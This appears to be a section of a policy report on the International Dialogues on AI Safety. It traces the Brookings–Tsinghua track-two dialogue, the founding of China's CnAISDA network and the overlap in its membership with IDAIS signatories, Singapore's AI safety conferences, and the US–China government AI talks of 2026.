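In their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight unofficial dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that were mainly about AI. Only two, including IDAIS, focused on the safety of the most advanced systems. They also found that participants in the dialogues were mostly experts in foreign policy and military affairs, with fewer scientists or people from industry. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue fits this description well.

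The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue started four years before IDAIS. In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at a peace forum, and Brookings then approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, about a U.S.–China dialogue. The first round took place in Beijing that October. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The American team has included John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who later led the team.

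The participants kept the discussions confidential for more than a year, until Fu and Allen (2020) revealed the topics of the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The teams had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, what data developers may train them on, and how the two countries could help create international rules. Both teams agreed that the weapons must comply with international law and operate under appropriate human control. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons by their degree of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated.

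The organizers developed several ways to get people past their prepared positions. Early on, each side wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained their purpose in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). If each side thinks the other does not understand the dangers, it has a reason to skimp on safety and rush its systems into use. The memos made that belief harder to hold. The designers of IDAIS hoped a public statement would have much the same effect, but the memos were private and more detailed.

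Later the teams moved on to war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled system causes an accident, without revealing which country the system belongs to. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Sometimes the Chinese team proposed the scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between the two teams' choices showed what each feared most.

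The teams created the glossary because they kept using the same words for different things. For terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes. They did not try to write shared definitions. The first instalment came out in August 2024. Xiao Qian said that an earlier glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged them, because the five recognized nuclear powers had agreed on it after ten years of difficult talks.

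Participants are proudest of the two teams' agreement, reached by the spring of 2024, that humans and not AI must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle of human control when they met in Lima that November. The experts had agreed on it first and had spent years trying to prepare for official talks, which suggests that they influenced the two governments. It doesn't prove it, because both governments fear an accidental nuclear war and could have reached the same principle without them.

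Xiao thought the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building trust among the experts, but that political tension had made progress difficult and limited. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass of Brookings called progress "very jagged" and said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. In the same conversation, R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, said it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He thought such talks were useful because experts can try out ideas while their governments remain free to disown the results, and because outsiders have time for long discussions and studies that serving officials cannot fit in.

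Fu Ying is the clearest personal link to IDAIS. She helped lead the Brookings dialogue from its first round and later signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Berggruen Institute, another link, helped fund the Brookings dialogue and published Fu and Allen's essays in Noema nearly four years before IDAIS-Venice. It is unclear whether Fu or the institute carried any particular proposal from one dialogue to the other.

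The two groups have sounded quite different on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board. In January 2025 Hass said that his Chinese counterparts seemed more sceptical than the Americans about how soon AGI would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. Dong Ting of CISS agreed that there was a gap, and thought that Chinese researchers tend to see intelligence as something built up through experience and that many Chinese companies cared more about practical uses. IDAIS-Beijing, by contrast, was about how to develop AGI safely, and its Chinese signatories warned of catastrophe. IDAIS probably attracts people who already worry about AGI, so its statements may make Chinese experts look more united than they are. Opinions may also be shifting. By June 2026 Lu Chuanying, who had taken part in the war games, was writing that AGI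 had become an issue of "paramount strategic importance".

The subjects of the two dialogues have also become more similar. Within about two months of IDAIS-London, both Edelman and Xiao were naming its two main concerns, cyberattacks and biological misuse, as common ground between China and the United States. They did not necessarily get this from IDAIS. Xiao took her list from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and Ng helped write in 2024.

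## How are the dialogues connected to AI safety institutes and official talks?

Seven of the ten experts listed for CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, have signed at least one IDAIS statement. The head of Singapore's institute has signed two. The dialogues have a much weaker link to official diplomacy. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold government talks on AI, but no IDAIS participant has a documented role in them.

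### A network to represent China abroad

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The hosts were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan runs. CnAISDA links existing organizations, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English.

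Britain's AISI, by contrast, is a government body with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. CnAISDA does not test models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, some CnAISDA members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, but under their own names.

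Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI risk, and that it also advises the government. A network suited Beijing because the government did not have to choose among the several groups that had been competing to become China's AI safety institute. Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA's role in Paris, wrote that it had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provided it. The word "safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name and after it in the Chinese name.

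Canada, France and India had already built their AISIs as networks, but CnAISDA's concerns are closer to those of the British institute. France and India launched their institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, whereas CnAISDA's founding document refers to "catastrophic or existential risks".

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) has a similar name to CnAISDA but is a separate organization. It works like an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models, which CnAISDA does not do. Its director, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is also one of CnAISDA's listed experts, so the two organizations are easy to confuse.

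### Seven of the ten experts

The study by Singer and colleagues names ten CnAISDA experts. The signatory lists IDAIS published for its first four meetings show which of them signed and when.

| CnAISDA expert | Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
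| Zhang Hongjiang | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Xue Lan | – | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Wang Zhongyuan | – | Signed | Signed | – |
| Wei Kai | – | – | – | Signed |
| Xu Wei | – | – | – | Signed |
| Zhou Bowen | – | – | – | – |
| Wei Liang | – | – | – | – |
| Hu Guodong | – | – | – | – |

Wei Kai and Xu Wei first signed five months after CnAISDA's launch, so their signatures cannot help explain the launch. Five of the ten experts on its list had signed before then, all of them in both Beijing and Venice. Tsinghua IIIS names four signatories for the London meeting, and only Yao is on the CnAISDA list.

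The count leaves out Fu Ying because CnAISDA's website does not mention her. She had signed the dialogues' statements in Beijing and Venice, and Singer and colleagues list her among the notable figures involved in building the network. Including her would bring the total to eight out of eleven, six of them before the launch. Ya-Qin Zhang, the only Chinese convenor of IDAIS besides Yao, is not on the list.

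The overlap is large, but China has few senior people who combine an interest in catastrophic AI risks with good government connections, so anyone organizing a dialogue or building a national network would have chosen many of the same people. Several had also worked on AI safety long before IDAIS. Fu led the drafting of AI principles in 2019 that included keeping AI controllable. Xue chaired the government advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms requiring AI to stay under human control.

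### Did IDAIS help to create CnAISDA?

The best evidence that the dialogues influenced CnAISDA is the document it presented in Paris. The document calls for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Red lines were the subject of the IDAIS statement from Beijing, and participants in Venice discussed early warning thresholds and AI safety institutes five months before CnAISDA's launch. The document also cites "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as a sign that countries wanted to cooperate. It does not name IDAIS, but the IDAIS consensus statements fit that description well.

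The Chinese wording is less striking. It also mentions red lines, but it asks only for early warnings about dangerous systems, without thresholds. Whoever prepared the English version may have picked a term that foreign readers would recognize. The term did not have to come from IDAIS, because AI companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds.

The timing also suggests that planning for CnAISDA began before the Venice meeting. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September, the month of the Venice meeting, he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. He might have brought the idea back from Venice, but this is less likely. The Oxford and Beijing meetings took place early enough to have had an effect.

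Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's international origins to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. Britain invited China, and Chinese scientists and officials saw the British and American governments announce the first AISIs. Some of China's leading AI experts then wanted China to have one too, and several said so at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Singer and colleagues mention the Oxford statement as one sign of growing concern among Chinese experts, but do not present it as the cause of what followed.

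Beijing had its own reasons for creating CnAISDA. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a bid for a place in international discussions after other countries had left China out of their network of AI safety institutes. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* likewise presents it as an apparent response to the American and British institutes. Officials could have had these motives without reading an IDAIS statement. The motives would also explain why CnAISDA has an English website but no laboratory.

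Singer and colleagues have some ties to IDAIS. One of them, Oliver Guest, had co-written the 2023 report on such dialogues with SAIF's Fynn Heide, and their study was published by the Carnegie Endowment, whose president signed the Venice statement. They gave Bletchley more credit than IDAIS even though these ties might have tempted them to favor IDAIS, which makes their account easier to trust on this point.

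Ideas may also have travelled from China to IDAIS. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later, the IDAIS participants in Venice made the same phrase the central idea of their statement, which Xue signed. He had also signed the Beijing statement that March, so he could have developed the idea partly in conversation with foreign scientists.

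Fu Ying defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio in the article in which she presented CnAISDA, although they had signed two statements together. Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to a catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

IDAIS probably helped a little in creating the network, which would probably exist without it. It gave five of the ten experts regular contact with Western colleagues and a public record of concern about catastrophic risks, which would have been useful to people proposing a Chinese AISI. After the launch, the network may have influenced IDAIS in turn, as CAICT's Wei Kai and Qi Zhi's Xu Wei joined the signatories when IDAIS met in Shanghai.

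### Have governments used the statements?

Ya-Qin Zhang claimed in 2024 that governments use the statements, so his claim can only concern policies up to then. The Chinese Communist Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety in that period came in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting of its leadership, set the goal of a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation referred to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which is a main topic of the IDAIS statements.

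In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". This later text more closely resembles the emergency planning proposed in Venice, but any government preparing for serious accidents might want the same things. The summary also came too late to be what Zhang had in mind.

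China's AI Industry Alliance released a domestic version of the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and 17 Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. No Chinese policy has a comparable public link to an IDAIS statement. Zhang may still be right in a weak sense, since officials can consult a text without citing it, and some heard the Beijing statement from the scientists themselves. But his own institute, Tsinghua AIR, did not repeat the claim in its long account of the London meeting.

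### Singapore and the network of institutes

Singapore's AISI belongs to the same circle through its head, Kwok-Yan Lam, although an AISI director's signature does not commit the government to anything.

Singapore's government also hosts conferences where Chinese and Western researchers meet. The first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place in April 2025. According to Euronews (2025), attendees included leaders from 11 countries, among them the United States and China, and representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who contributed to the conference report, said that the Paris summit two months earlier had wrongly suggested that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

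The participant list published by SCAI (2025) includes Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and a researcher from Tsinghua, and the organizers also published a profile of SAIF's Saad Siddiqui. Lu and Gleave had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice and would sign another in Shanghai that July. The list has 111 entries, several times the number of signatories at any of the first four IDAIS meetings, so a few shared names are to be expected at a conference on this subject.

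The first exchange produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. Singapore's government held a second exchange in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It is meant to persuade governments and companies to invest enough in safety research to keep up with AI's growing abilities. Rivals can agree on this more easily than on red lines, because a country can pay for research without giving up any system it wants to build. IDAIS asks for much more than the Singapore conferences do, but unlike them, it has no government backing.

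China's position among the AISIs is weaker. It was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in February 2025 DigiChina described its role in the members' meetings and joint tests as uncertain. There is no sign that it has joined since. CnAISDA's founders want the United Nations to be the central forum for discussing AI governance, with AISIs around the world sharing what they learn. That would let China take part in the discussions without joining the existing network.

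Membership may also be worth less than it seemed in 2024. The United States, the network's first chair, had promised it $11 million, but $3.8 million of that was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled. CnAISDA can still work with individual countries, as BAAI has done with Singapore. Britain's AISI has also approached Chinese organizations.

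### The government talks of 2026

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weak points. This reason for meeting differs from the one IDAIS gives, and is perhaps easier to defend in Washington.

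On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in Manhattan that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the governments had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

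During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the governments reached a broader agreement to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold its next round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a warning is of little use if nobody on the receiving side has the authority to act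 on it.

The two governments have therefore met at least once under the new arrangement, in September. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as due that month. There is no public report that it took place.

The agenda has a good deal in common with the IDAIS statements. In Venice the signatories proposed that national authorities report AI incidents, and in London they asked for testing before release and for arrangements between the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. But these are also obvious topics for two governments that fear an accident. Bessent said that Trump had ordered the discussion of advanced AI, and the published accounts do not mention IDAIS.

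Xue Lan and Tegmark came closest to Washington politics. On 30 April 2026, they spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who is not part of the administration, convened it. The meeting took place shortly before the Beijing summit but was not part of the government talks. No IDAIS scientist is publicly known to be advising either delegation.
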